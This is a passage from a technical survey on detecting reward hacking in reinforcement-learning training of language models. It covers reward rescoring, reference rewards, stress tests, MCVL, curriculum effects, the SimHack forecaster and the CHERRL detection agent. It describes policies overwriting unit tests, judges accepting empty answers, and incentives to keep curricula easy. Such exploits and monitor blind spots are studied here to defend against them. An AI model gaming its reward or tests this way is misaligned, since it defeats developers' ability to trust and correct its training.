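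Adding the training step to the context would not help, because no step occurs both before and after the change. As with thresholds for each stage, developers could use earlier clean runs to set expected rates that rise as the policy learns. This would flag an exploit that suddenly raises the pass rate, but it would also flag a better optimiser or a lucky run.

Updating the expected rates from recent rollouts would account for honest learning without requiring data from earlier runs, but like any rolling baseline, it could hide an exploit that grows slowly. Steiner and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier surgical chart, which included each new series of patients in its estimate of acceptable performance.

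Disagreement between the training grader and a reference reward should be less sensitive to learning than the training reward itself, because a policy that solves more problems should score higher on both. A context-aware test on the disagreement rate could account for the grader making more mistakes on some types of task. The test would still need a reference that fails rollouts that exploit the grader, and honest learning could change the rate slightly if better solutions are easier or harder to grade.

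## Scoring the same outputs under the old and the new reward

When the log contains no outputs scored under both the old and the new reward, developers who have kept the outputs can run the new grader on old outputs, or the old grader on new ones. They can then use these extra scores to separate the effect of the change in scoring from the effect of changes in the policy.

### Splitting the change

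Let V(π, R) be the average score that reward version R gives to the outputs of policy π. The log contains V(π₀, R₀) from before the change and V(π₁, R₁) from some time after it. Adding and subtracting V(π₀, R₁), the new reward's average on the old policy's outputs, gives

V(π₁, R₁) − V(π₀, R₀) = [V(π₀, R₁) − V(π₀, R₀)] + [V(π₁, R₁) − V(π₀, R₁)]

The first bracket is the scoring part, since only the reward version differs. The second is the behaviour part, since only the policy differs.

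Suppose every attempt passes or fails, and both policies attempt the same tasks.

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's outputs | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| New policy's outputs | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The logged reward rises by 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.70. The scoring part is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, and the behaviour part is 0.70 − 0.45 = +0.25. The new grader is stricter, and the policy has changed much more than the raw rise suggests.

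With 1,000 independent outputs from each policy, the behaviour part has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The scoring part is more precise because both graders score the same outputs. If the new grader fails 150 outputs that the old one passed and the graders agree on the rest, the scoring part's standard error is about 1.1 points.

If the task mix changes at the same time, the developers can first reweight the old policy's outputs to match the new mix. Suppose this lowers the outputs' average score under the new reward from 0.45 to 0.40. The rise of 0.10 is then the sum of the changes due to scoring (−0.15), task mix (−0.05) and behaviour (+0.30).

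The split also handles a retrained reward model whose zero point has moved. If the new model adds ten points to every score, all ten go into the scoring part. A change of scale is harder, because doubling every score also doubles the behaviour part. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) rescales reward models to a mean of zero and a variance of one before comparing them, since neither adjustment affects which policy scores higher. A monitor could do the same, using one set of stored outputs to rescale both models.

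### The order of the split

The developers could just as well measure the change in behaviour under the old reward and the change in scoring on the new policy's outputs. The behaviour part is then 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02, and the scoring part is 0.70 − 0.58 = +0.12. The total is still 0.10, but both parts have changed sign.

Neither order is wrong. They give different results because the old and new rewards score the policy's change in behaviour differently. In Su and Cardie's run with an adaptive length penalty, for example, the average reward rose by about five points while accuracy slipped. Suppose accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.60 and responses shrank from 5,000 tokens to 1,750 as the penalty went from 0.001 per token to zero. Rescoring the old outputs without the penalty attributes +5.00 to scoring and −0.02 to behaviour. Scoring the new outputs with the old penalty instead attributes +3.23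 to behaviour, because the policy learned to write shorter responses and the old reward penalised length.

The first order is usually more practical for a monitor. It needs only one pass of the new grader over old outputs, and it measures the behaviour part with the reward that the policy is now optimising. The second order needs a working copy of the old grader, which the developers may not have if it used a hosted judge model that the provider has withdrawn. Either way, the developers need to store everything the grader reads, such as the files a program changed, as well as the text of the answer.

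### Rescoring before training resumes

Developers can score the same outputs under both rewards before the policy has trained on the new one, and the individual scores are more informative than the average. The repair has probably worked if the policy rewrote the tests in most of the outputs that lose points, but if the losses are spread evenly across honest solutions, the new grader may just be stricter.

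Outputs that gain points need checking too, because the next updates will make them more common. In the invented run, where passing earns a bonus of 3, suppose the new grader has a flaw that gives this bonus to 35% of the stored outputs that previously failed. The average reward across all the previously failing outputs would rise by 1.05 before any update. But rescoring can't reveal a flaw that affects only outputs the old policy never produced.

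In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that shows roughly how large the scoring part can be. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. Every five steps, another language model read 32 rollouts and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Each penalty subtracted 0.5 from the score of any reply that showed the habit.

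They also trained a policy without penalties, then checked its final replies against all 20 penalties found in the first run. More than 90% of the replies triggered at least one penalty, and the average was over four per reply. About 60% began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start of training. Applying all 20 penalties to the same replies would have lowered their average score from about 1.00 to below −1.00.

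### Adding a reference reward

The behaviour part still combines learning and exploitation, and the developers need a reference reward to tell them apart. Suppose the old policy's outputs average 0.50 under the reference reward and the new policy's average 0.47. The new policy scores 0.25 higher than the old one under the new reward but no better under the reference, which suggests exploitation.

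The three-point fall is weak evidence by itself. With 1,000 independent pass-or-fail results from each policy, its standard error is about 2.2 points. The developers would need about 2,200 results from each policy for a three-point fall to equal two standard errors. But 1,000 from each are enough to show that the reference has not risen by anything close to 25 points.

Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks as the reference. Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. With penalties, the policy scored lower on the reward model late in training (0.92 compared with 1.00) but higher on the benchmark (3.84 compared with 3.39). Creative writing showed the same pattern. A monitor that treated a lower training reward as a bad sign would have ranked the two runs in the wrong order.

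*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints of small, GPT-2-scale models to look for exploitation that averages hide. It counts a change between checkpoints as exploitation if the training reward rose and an outside judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, some individual prompts showed exploitation even though the checkpoint averages did not.

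Random variation could explain much of that result, because the method counts almost any change in score, however small. The table shows the setting most prone to exploitation.

| Training reward | Outside judge | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 26 |
| Rose | Fell | 37 |
| Fell | Rose | 30 |
| Fell | Fell | 27 |
| At least one did not change | | 136 |

If the two scores moved independently and at random, each of the first four rows would have about 30 transitions. The 37 counted as exploitation are not clearly more than that. Comparing prompts one by one is still worthwhile, but a monitor should treat a prompt as evidence of exploitation only if the change is large or repeated.

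### Choosing a reference and paying for it

The easiest reference to set up is usually a set of held-out tests, such as unit tests that the policy can't read or change. These work best when they come from a different source than the training tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same performance as training directly on its test set, even though the resulting models struggled when conditions changed. A shortcut that works on both sets would look like real progress on the test set.

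For essays and other open-ended work, developers can freeze a stronger judge model, and their choice of judge determines which flaws they can find. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two problems. In one, the training judge gives credit for criteria that stronger judges mark as unmet. In the other, the answer meets the criteria, but judges working without the rubric rate it worse overall. A stronger judge with the same rubric can reveal only the first. In the paper's medical and science tasks, weak training judges produced large gains that did not carry over to the reference judges. Stronger training judges reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

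A frozen judge can add a lot of computation. In each experiment, Wolf and colleagues scored 2,000 outputs every 300 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter reference model. The scoring took about 18 hours per experiment, compared with about 35 hours for the training itself. Scoring time was high relative to training time partly because the policy had only 410 million parameters. Scoring a tenth as many outputs would take about two hours, but the measurements would be noisier or less frequent.

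Human review is slower still. If each output takes five minutes, reviewing the 4,400 outputs in the earlier example would take one person about 370 hours. People also disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists rated model responses inconsistently even with a shared rubric and calibration. A practical compromise is to run automatic references regularly and have people review the outputs whose reference scores differ most from the training reward.

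### How a reference goes out of date

Leaving a measure out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against a language-model monitor can make a separate deception probe less reliable, and that training against the probe can do the same to the monitor. The developers should therefore periodically compare the reference with human judgements on recent outputs.

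A deliberate change of goal causes a different problem. Suppose the reference gives equal weight to accuracy and completeness, and both start at 0.50. The developers decide that answers are too long and introduce a reward that no longer includes completeness. Accuracy then rises to 0.60 and completeness falls to 0.34. The reference score falls from 0.50 to 0.47, as in the example of exploitation, even though the policy has done what the developers wanted.

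Reporting the reference's components separately would show which ones still matter. The developers can then keep those, such as accuracy, and replace the rest. They should score one set of stored outputs under both the old and the new reference, as they do for the reward, to separate changes caused by the new scoring from changes in the model's behaviour. They shouldn't derive the new reference from the new training reward, because both would probably have the same flaws.

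### Evaluator Stress Tests

Another approach keeps the reward version fixed and changes the outputs. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled edits to the policy's outputs during training. Some edits change only the formatting, while others damage the content. A good grader's scores should change a lot when the content is damaged and hardly at all when only the formatting changes.

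Suppose an answer scores 0.70. Removing its headings and bold text lowers the score to 0.45, but replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowers it only to 0.67. The score for this answer depends more on formatting than on whether that step is correct, so if scores rose as the policy started using more headings, the improvement is suspect.

The published accuracy figures are little evidence of how well these edits work. The original July 2025 version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), had no such test. It used six other detectors, which looked for signs such as unusual action sequences and a falling correlation between the training reward and the true objective. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the combined detectors had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. The January 2026 rewrite, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and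 LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, gives the same two figures for reinforcement learning, so they appear to describe the earlier combination of detectors.

One of the original detectors learns the normal ratio of training reward to true objective and flags episodes that depart from it, so it could raise a false alarm when developers replace the reward. Doubling the reward, for example, would double the ratio. A stress test needs no history, so developers can run it on a new grader immediately. They can also apply the test's edits to stored outputs and compare how much the old and new graders' scores change, which would show whether the new grader is easier to influence through formatting.

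Whoever runs the test would still have to decide which score changes are legitimate. If the new reward is meant to favor a particular citation format, removing the citations should lower the score. The test also covers only the edits someone thought to make. Wang and colleagues describe its scope as surface features such as formatting and length, so it isn't designed to find a policy that rewrites its own tests.

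### MCVL

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method meant to stop exploitation before the policy learns it. MCVL works with learners that store transitions and train on them repeatedly. A transition is a single step of experience, recorded as the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

MCVL maintains a model R̂ that predicts the reward for each action and a value function Q that predicts the total future reward. When a new transition's reward differs enough from the prediction, it does the following:

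1. Make two copies of the learner and train both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. Run both resulting policies and estimate the return of each, using the current R̂ and Q without updating them.
3. Keep the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

The estimated return over n steps is

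Ĝ = Σₜ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If this estimate is always within ε of the true return, keeping a transition can't make the forecast policy more than 2ε worse than the alternative.

MCVL needs initial data without exploitation, so that R̂ and Q start out with reasonable predictions. In one test, an agent had to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gave a false bonus of 5. An ordinary learner pressed that cell repeatedly and moved the box down. MCVL rejected the transitions that led to this behaviour. In four simple grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each run ten times, MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

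Much of this protection may come from having a reward model trained on clean data. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method that froze this model after its initial training and accepted every transition. It matched the learner given the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in a task where a supervisor was sometimes absent, its performance collapsed, while MCVL's did not. On the robot tasks, MCVL made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

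Opryshko and colleagues did not test deliberate changes of reward, but MCVL would probably resist many of them. The new rewards would differ from its predictions and trigger checks, and MCVL would then score the resulting policies with the old R̂ and Q. In the earlier example, the new policy scores 0.58 under the old reward and the old policy scores 0.60. A rule that allowed no loss under the old reward would therefore reject the change, whether the new reward was flawed or exactly what the developers wanted.

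A new reward that agrees with the old one should cause fewer problems. In a variant of the box task, the bonus was at the top, so collecting it did not interfere with moving the box up. MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy. If the new reward conflicts with the old one, the developers would have to rescore the stored transitions, check them for exploits, and retrain R̂ and Q before continuing. Changes to the tasks can also cause problems, even when they are purely visual. For example, increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten made detection less consistent.

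Applying MCVL to a large language model would take a lot of compute. In three of the four grid worlds, each check trained both copies for at least 5,000 updates. The experiments also used a different kind of learner from GRPO, which trains on groups of fresh rollouts and has no value function.

### Exploitation across rounds of retraining

Each retraining of a reward model is a natural time to rescore old outputs. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of retraining. In each round, a large reference model chose between the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, in place of human annotators. The new reward model was much smaller, and the policy trained on it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations eight times.

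Exploitation declined over the rounds. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point eventually scored below zero on the reference model. In the fourth, their scores stayed positive when each round restarted from the original policy. Training each reward model on the preference data from every round worked best. Improvements shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained in every configuration.

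Results were much worse when each round started from the previous round's final policy, and the average reference score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which left it little to learn from. A retrained reward model might therefore correctly lower the scores of old exploiting outputs, making the scoring part negative, without the policy recovering afterwards.

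A good result on stored outputs also doesn't guarantee that the new reward model will stay accurate. In every round, the distributions of training and reference scores first became more similar, then diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point. So developers would need to keep scoring new outputs with the reference after each retraining.

These policies and reward models were very small, but Baldo and colleagues found a similar limit with their 35-billion-parameter model. They retrained the reward model on the habits they had found using their penalties, and a policy trained on that model alone still exploited it. Adding penalties during training still gave better results on the outside benchmark.

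## How the curriculum affects when exploitation starts

A planned change can cause exploitation, although the methods described so far treat the two as separate causes of a shift in reward. Moving to harder tasks makes honest successes rarer, so the policy learns more from each exploit that works.

### Why harder tasks favour exploits

With pass-or-fail scoring, GRPO gives each passing rollout an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of the group that passes. In a group of eight, each passing rollout gets 0.77 if five pass, but 2.65 if it is the only one. Moving to tasks that the policy rarely solves can therefore more than triple the advantage of an exploit that counts as a pass.

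Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging the answers. Some judges accepted empty answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that included them. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems. Exploitation took hold in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems (which the original model solved 17% of the time) and in none of the runs on easy problems (which it solved 76% of the time). The judges accepted empty answers equally often in both sets, but each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. The two sets drew on different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

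Training can even make an exploit rarer on easy tasks. Lyu and colleagues calculate the expected push that training gives to an exploit as

p(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is how often the policy produces the exploit, f is how often the judge accepts it, and q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts an exploit half the time and accepts 65% of all answers, the push is −0.31p and the exploit fades. If a planned move to harder problems then cuts overall acceptance to 20%, the push becomes +0.75p and the exploit spreads, even though neither the judge nor the policy has changed. Lyu and colleagues did not switch problems during a run, but their formula implies that a switch could start exploitation.

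*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar pattern in code. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the tests for LeetCode problems. It learned to do so in all ten runs on a hard set, but in only six of ten on an easier set, where exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which suggests that the easier problems prevented some exploitation rather than just delaying it.

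Difficulty also affects exploitation outside training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five already trained models puzzles such as Wordle, with planted exploits such as a hidden file containing the answer. Most of the models used the exploits more often as the puzzles got harder. Advantages can't explain this, because the models weren't being trained. Harder tasks may also make a policy more likely to try an exploit.

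Very easy tasks can also lead to early exploitation. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company blog post, describes rewarding a small model for following writing instructions and, secretly, for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 when they were trivial, and after 77 when the model could improve at them gradually. Using the word raised the score even when a response already followed the instructions perfectly, whereas Lyu and colleagues' exploits never earned more than a correct answer. The risk in an easy stage therefore depends on whether an exploit can earn more reward than doing the task perfectly.

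### How SimHack simulates a training run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva present a simulator that forecasts, before training starts, when exploitation will become dominant under a given training plan. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the reward. Their data come from 325 runs under 33 training recipes, which differ in settings such as model size, task order, learning rate and the number of rollouts per task. The models are versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the policy could overwrite the tests, and in the other 20 it could hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

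The simulator doesn't represent the model's parameters. For each task, it stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, exploiting or neither, starting from the untrained policy's results. Each simulated step has four parts:

1. Take the tasks that the schedule sets for that step.
2. Draw a behaviour for each rollout from its task's probabilities.
3. Calculate each rollout's advantage roughly as GRPO would.
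4. Update the probabilities for all tasks, including those outside the batch.

In simplified form, the update is

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

where Sₜ is the table of probabilities, Bₜ is the batch of simulated rollouts, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The ∝ sign means that each task's probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The term α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a task already has. The term β adds new ones, so a rewarded exploit on one task can make exploitation more likely on another.

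The working version applies this update to log-odds. Apart from a smoothing term, it is

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + ρₜ(Aₜ ⊙ Δₜ + bₜ)

where Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of a correct or exploiting rollout relative to "neither", and ρₜ follows the learning rate. A and b correspond to α and β. Suppose a policy starts out solving a task 20% of the time and exploiting it 1% of the time. If only the log-odds of exploiting change, a shift of 3 raises exploitation to 17% and a shift of 5 raises it to 60%. Steady growth in the log-odds can therefore look like a sudden outbreak.

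Deng and colleagues fitted the update rule to 10 runs of the smaller model, all with the same random task order, by choosing the parameters that made the recorded behaviours most likely. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model, 100 times each. They used none of that model's training runs, but they did need to estimate its starting behaviour from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems (about a million rollouts).

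### How accurate the forecasts were

Each of the eight recipes also had 10 real runs. Deng and colleagues repeatedly set five of these aside, then compared SimHack's forecast for those five with a forecast based on the other five.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

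SimHack can do better than real runs because onset varies widely between repeats of the same recipe, which makes the median of five runs noisy. Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which uses a lower learning rate. Its runs may never have reached onset, since the paper assigns such runs the final step. Without that recipe, the average error would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for real runs, so SimHack's advantage would be about the same.

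The 20th percentile is the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. It matters more than the median for deciding when to start checking. Overall, SimHack forecast it barely better than five real runs did. For the recipe with 32 rollouts per task, SimHack did much worse, with a loss of 0.144 compared with 0.038 for the real runs. The loss weights late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones, so 0.144 is equivalent to a forecast 18% too late or 72% too early.

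### The same tasks in a different order

Deng and colleagues also compared eight orders of the same set of problems. Four were standard: random, easiest first, and the problems most prone to exploitation either first or last. The team designed the other four by hand and selected them using the simulator's predictions. In real training, exploitation started 96.6% later on average with the selected orders than with the standard ones. The selected orders also had a 4.7% relative gain in honest accuracy before exploitation started, so the delay did not seem to come from slower learning.

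Across the eight orders, simulated and real onset had a rank correlation of 0.79. A simulator that put all four selected orders after all four standard ones, but ranked them at random within each group, would average about 0.76. The result therefore mainly supports using the simulator to separate much safer orders from riskier ones, rather than to rank orders within each group.

Exploitation started earlier when training began with easy problems than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, where correct rollouts are rare and compete only weakly with exploits. Lyu and colleagues' results on advantages fit that explanation, although neither paper tests it directly. The explanation is also compatible with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduce exploitation, because their easier problems replaced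 hard ones, whereas an easy-first order only postpones the hard ones.

Exploitation also started earlier with more rollouts per task. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts, a training step with 16 tasks and 16 rollouts per task has a 23% chance of producing at least one example. With 64 rollouts per task, the chance is 64%. Developers who increase the number of rollouts per task partway through a run could therefore cause the model to discover a rare exploit sooner.

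These results change how to interpret an alarm after a planned change. With the hypothetical detector in the two-by-two test, such an alarm barely raised the probability of exploitation above its 10% base rate. If the planned change raises the base rate to 30%, the probability after an alarm is 31%. The alarm is no more informative than before, and the probability is higher because the base rate is higher. Muting a detector after a move to harder tasks could therefore disable it when the risk of exploitation is greatest.

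The evidence covers two known loopholes and small models, and the main accuracy figures come from only one of the loopholes, overwriting the tests. The method also needs earlier runs with labelled exploiting rollouts, so it can't forecast an exploit that the labels don't cover. The labels include failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that came with sabotaged tests, so onset could come earlier than it would under a definition limited to successful exploitation.

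### Using a forecast as a baseline

The tests for unexplained change lack a baseline that rises as the policy learns. A forecast for a particular schedule could give a monitor that baseline. Deng and colleagues used their forecasts to choose recipes and did not test them for monitoring.

One version would simulate the schedule many times with the probability of exploitation held at zero. Suppose the curriculum moves to harder tasks at step 100, and 95% of the simulated runs have a pass rate between 22% and 31% at step 120. A drop from 60% to 27% in the real run would be normal, but a pass rate of 38% would be higher than learning without exploitation should produce on the new tasks. The range would have to be wider than the simulated one, because the simulator has errors. Simulating runs without exploitation is also an extrapolation, since the simulator learned from runs in which exploits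 and correct answers competed.

A second version would keep exploitation in the simulation and use the range of simulated onset times to schedule checks. If 5% of simulated runs reach onset by step 90 and half by step 140, the developers could start frequent scoring with a reference reward around step 60. They should start well before the range because half the rollouts are already exploiting at onset, as Deng and colleagues define it. An onset earlier than any in the forecast would suggest either a bad forecast or an exploit that the simulator doesn't cover. An onset inside the range would still be exploitation, so the monitor must not treat it as normal.

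In the nearest tested precedent, Lyu and colleagues forecast which exploit would appear and when, before each of ten runs. They estimated the number of rewarded exploits per step by multiplying the number of rollouts by how often the policy produced an exploit and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 rollouts, rates of 2% and 60% give about three per step. In their main runs, exploitation took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded examples, which would take 76 to 262 steps at that constant rate and fewer as the exploit spread. They named the right exploit in nine of the ten runs, and its onset fell inside the 90% forecast window each time. Six of those nine onsets came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so the forecasts tended to be late. Each run used a fixed set of problems, so the experiment did not include a planned change.

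Developers could revise a forecast during training, since *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a probe that gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained exploitation.

### When exploited scores move the schedule

The curriculum can affect exploitation whether it is fixed or adaptive, but exploitation can affect the curriculum only if it is adaptive. Suppose the policy moves to the next stage when 70% of its rollouts pass. Without exploits, it solves 60% of the first stage's problems and would stay there. But it also finds an exploit that works on 30% of the attempts it would otherwise fail, which raises its pass rate to 72% and moves it to the next stage.

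| Point in the run | Solved | Exploited | Total passes | Exploited share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 60% | 12% | 72% | 17% |
| Start of stage 2 | 10% | 27% | 37% | 73% |
| Later in stage 2 | 10% | 60% | 70% | 86% |

The exploited passes push the total pass rate over 70%, so the rule advances the policy too early. The policy solves only 10% of the harder problems, so most of its passes are now exploits. The advantage of each pass rises from about 0.62 to 1.30, so training reinforces the exploit more strongly. When exploitation reaches 60% of rollouts, the rule advances the policy again, even though the policy hasn't improved at the second stage.

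With the invented run's scoring, the average reward falls from 2.66 to 1.61, then recovers to 2.60. A curriculum that is working well would produce the same drop and recovery. The developers could catch the exploitation by checking a sample of passes with a reference reward before each advance. At the end of stage 1, a random sample of 30 passes would include at least one exploit 99.6% of the time.

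*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind to train models on 400 types of automatically generated problem. For each type, the system raises the maximum difficulty by one level when the policy passes at least 90% of its attempts at the current maximum, then restarts the count. The high threshold makes a premature advance less likely, because an exploit would have to work on most of the attempts that the policy would otherwise fail. But the training method also discards any problem on which all rollouts get the same reward. If an exploit worked on every rollout for a problem, that problem would disappear from the training batches, so a monitor would need the discarded rollouts too.

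Other rules adjust the difficulty in both directions. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, set a target difficulty T between 0 and 100 and update it after each step:

T′ = T + 50 · tanh(2(R − 0.5))

Here R is the average pass rate, and the system keeps T′ within the available range of difficulty. In their experiments, the rule held the pass rate near 0.5 while difficulty rose steadily. They did not study exploitation, but under this formula, an exploit that raised the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the target by 19 points at the next step. The harder tasks would then tend to lower the pass rate again.

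Suppose the exploit works on a share x of the attempts that the policy would otherwise fail. The pass rate then returns to the target of 0.5 when the policy honestly solves (0.5 − x)/(1 − x) of its tasks, which is 37.5% for x = 0.2 and 16.7% for x = 0.4. If x is above 0.5, no task is hard enough to bring the pass rate down to the target, so the rule raises the difficulty to the maximum. Comparing difficulty with a reference reward could reveal this.

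A curriculum could also make tasks easier when scores fall after developers fix an exploited grader. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) describes a rule that lowers the difficulty when the average reward falls below a threshold, and *RLAnything* (2026) describes one that has a language model rewrite tasks to be easier when accuracy is too low. If the lower scores after a fix triggered either rule, the reward would recover partly because the tasks were easier, which could make the policy look as though it had relearned the original tasks.

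Adaptive rules also make forecasts harder. The simulator would have to apply the curriculum's rule to its own simulated results at every step, and a small error in the pass rate could change which tasks came next. Adaptive rules can also break the unconfoundedness assumption behind context-aware tests, because the policy's results affect when the new period begins.

### An incentive to change the tasks

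In these examples, exploited passes move the schedule as a side effect, and the policy isn't rewarded for moving it. But a policy that could influence its future tasks might also benefit from making them easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the general problem of algorithms whose behaviour changes their own inputs. For example, a system that predicts which articles people will click can increase its accuracy either by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

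They call an incentive to do this "present" if it would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does act on it. An incentive can therefore be present but hidden.

Krueger and colleagues tested agents on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent played against its own previous move. Defecting gained the agent half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Agents trained only on the immediate reward learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. The selection process had exposed an incentive that had no visible effect under ordinary training. Rotating the agents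 through copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited a different agent, greatly reduced the effect, but rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Krueger and colleagues' reasoning also applies to curricula, although they did not study them. GRPO compares a rollout only with others on the same task, so it gives the policy no direct credit for failing now to get easier tasks later. Developers could reveal that incentive by training several policies under an adaptive curriculum and keeping the one with the highest average reward, since a policy that kept its own curriculum easy could be selected. Comparing the policies on a fixed set of tasks, scored with a reference reward, would remove that advantage.

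## Detectors of exploitation tested in training runs

Drift detectors and conditional tests use numbers that a run already logs. Other monitors use the text a policy writes, or its internal activity while it writes, and researchers have tested several of these in runs where a policy learned an exploit. The reward rule stayed the same throughout each run, so there is no direct evidence of how these monitors handle a planned change, though what they measure gives some indication.

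### A judge with a known bias

To test whether a monitor finds the onset of exploitation, researchers need to know when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, presents CHERRL, a test environment that makes this possible by adding a flaw of known size to the reward. One judge model scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge looks only for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

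R_train = R_clean + αb

where R_clean is the first judge's score, which serves as the reference reward, and b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions. In separate runs, the second judge gave a bonus for particular words, a format, polite or reassuring phrases, or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover in time. The exploits also made the model worse at its task. Training without a bonus raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

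CHERRL uses two measures to date the onset. The first is the average gap between the two rewards:

G(t) = average of (R_train − R_clean) = α × (share of outputs that earn the bonus)

The clean judge's mistakes cancel out because both rewards include the same clean score. The second measure, shortcut prevalence, is the share of high-scoring outputs (those with a training reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules.

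Each measure, averaged over five steps, has to pass its own threshold. The team tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 combinations gives a candidate onset date. The most common date is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest show how much it depends on the thresholds.

Four of the six onsets were sharp, with each onset's candidates within 14 steps of each other. The format exploit spread slowly, and its candidates ranged from step 301 to step 443. Qwen3-4B often failed to write this format even when asked for it directly, succeeding only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

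If the developers rewrote the rubric during a run, G(t) would not change unless the policy did, because both rewards would use the new rubric. But changing the size of the bonus can produce an onset even when the policy stays the same. Suppose 12% of outputs contain the feature, and 60% of those and 30% of the others score at least 0.99. The gap is 0.06 and prevalence is 21%, so none of the 12 combinations gives an onset. If the developers double α to 1, every output with the feature scores at least 1. The gap rises to 0.12 and prevalence to 31%, which satisfies all 12 combinations.

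Dividing the gap by α, the size of the flaw, would correct the first measure, but nobody knows α in an ordinary run. A larger flaw may also make exploitation start sooner. In separate health runs with a bonus for certain words, exploitation began at step 133 when α was 0.3, at step 91 when it was 0.5, and at step 70 when it was 1.0.

### An agent that reads the training log

CHERRL also introduces a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading rollouts, counting phrases and running its own code. The agent has access to the tasks, rubrics, outputs and training reward, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It typically compares outputs from early and late in the run, looks for a feature that has become common, and then searches the steps in between to find when that feature began to spread.

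The table compares its estimates with those of a fixed monitor, which reads the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
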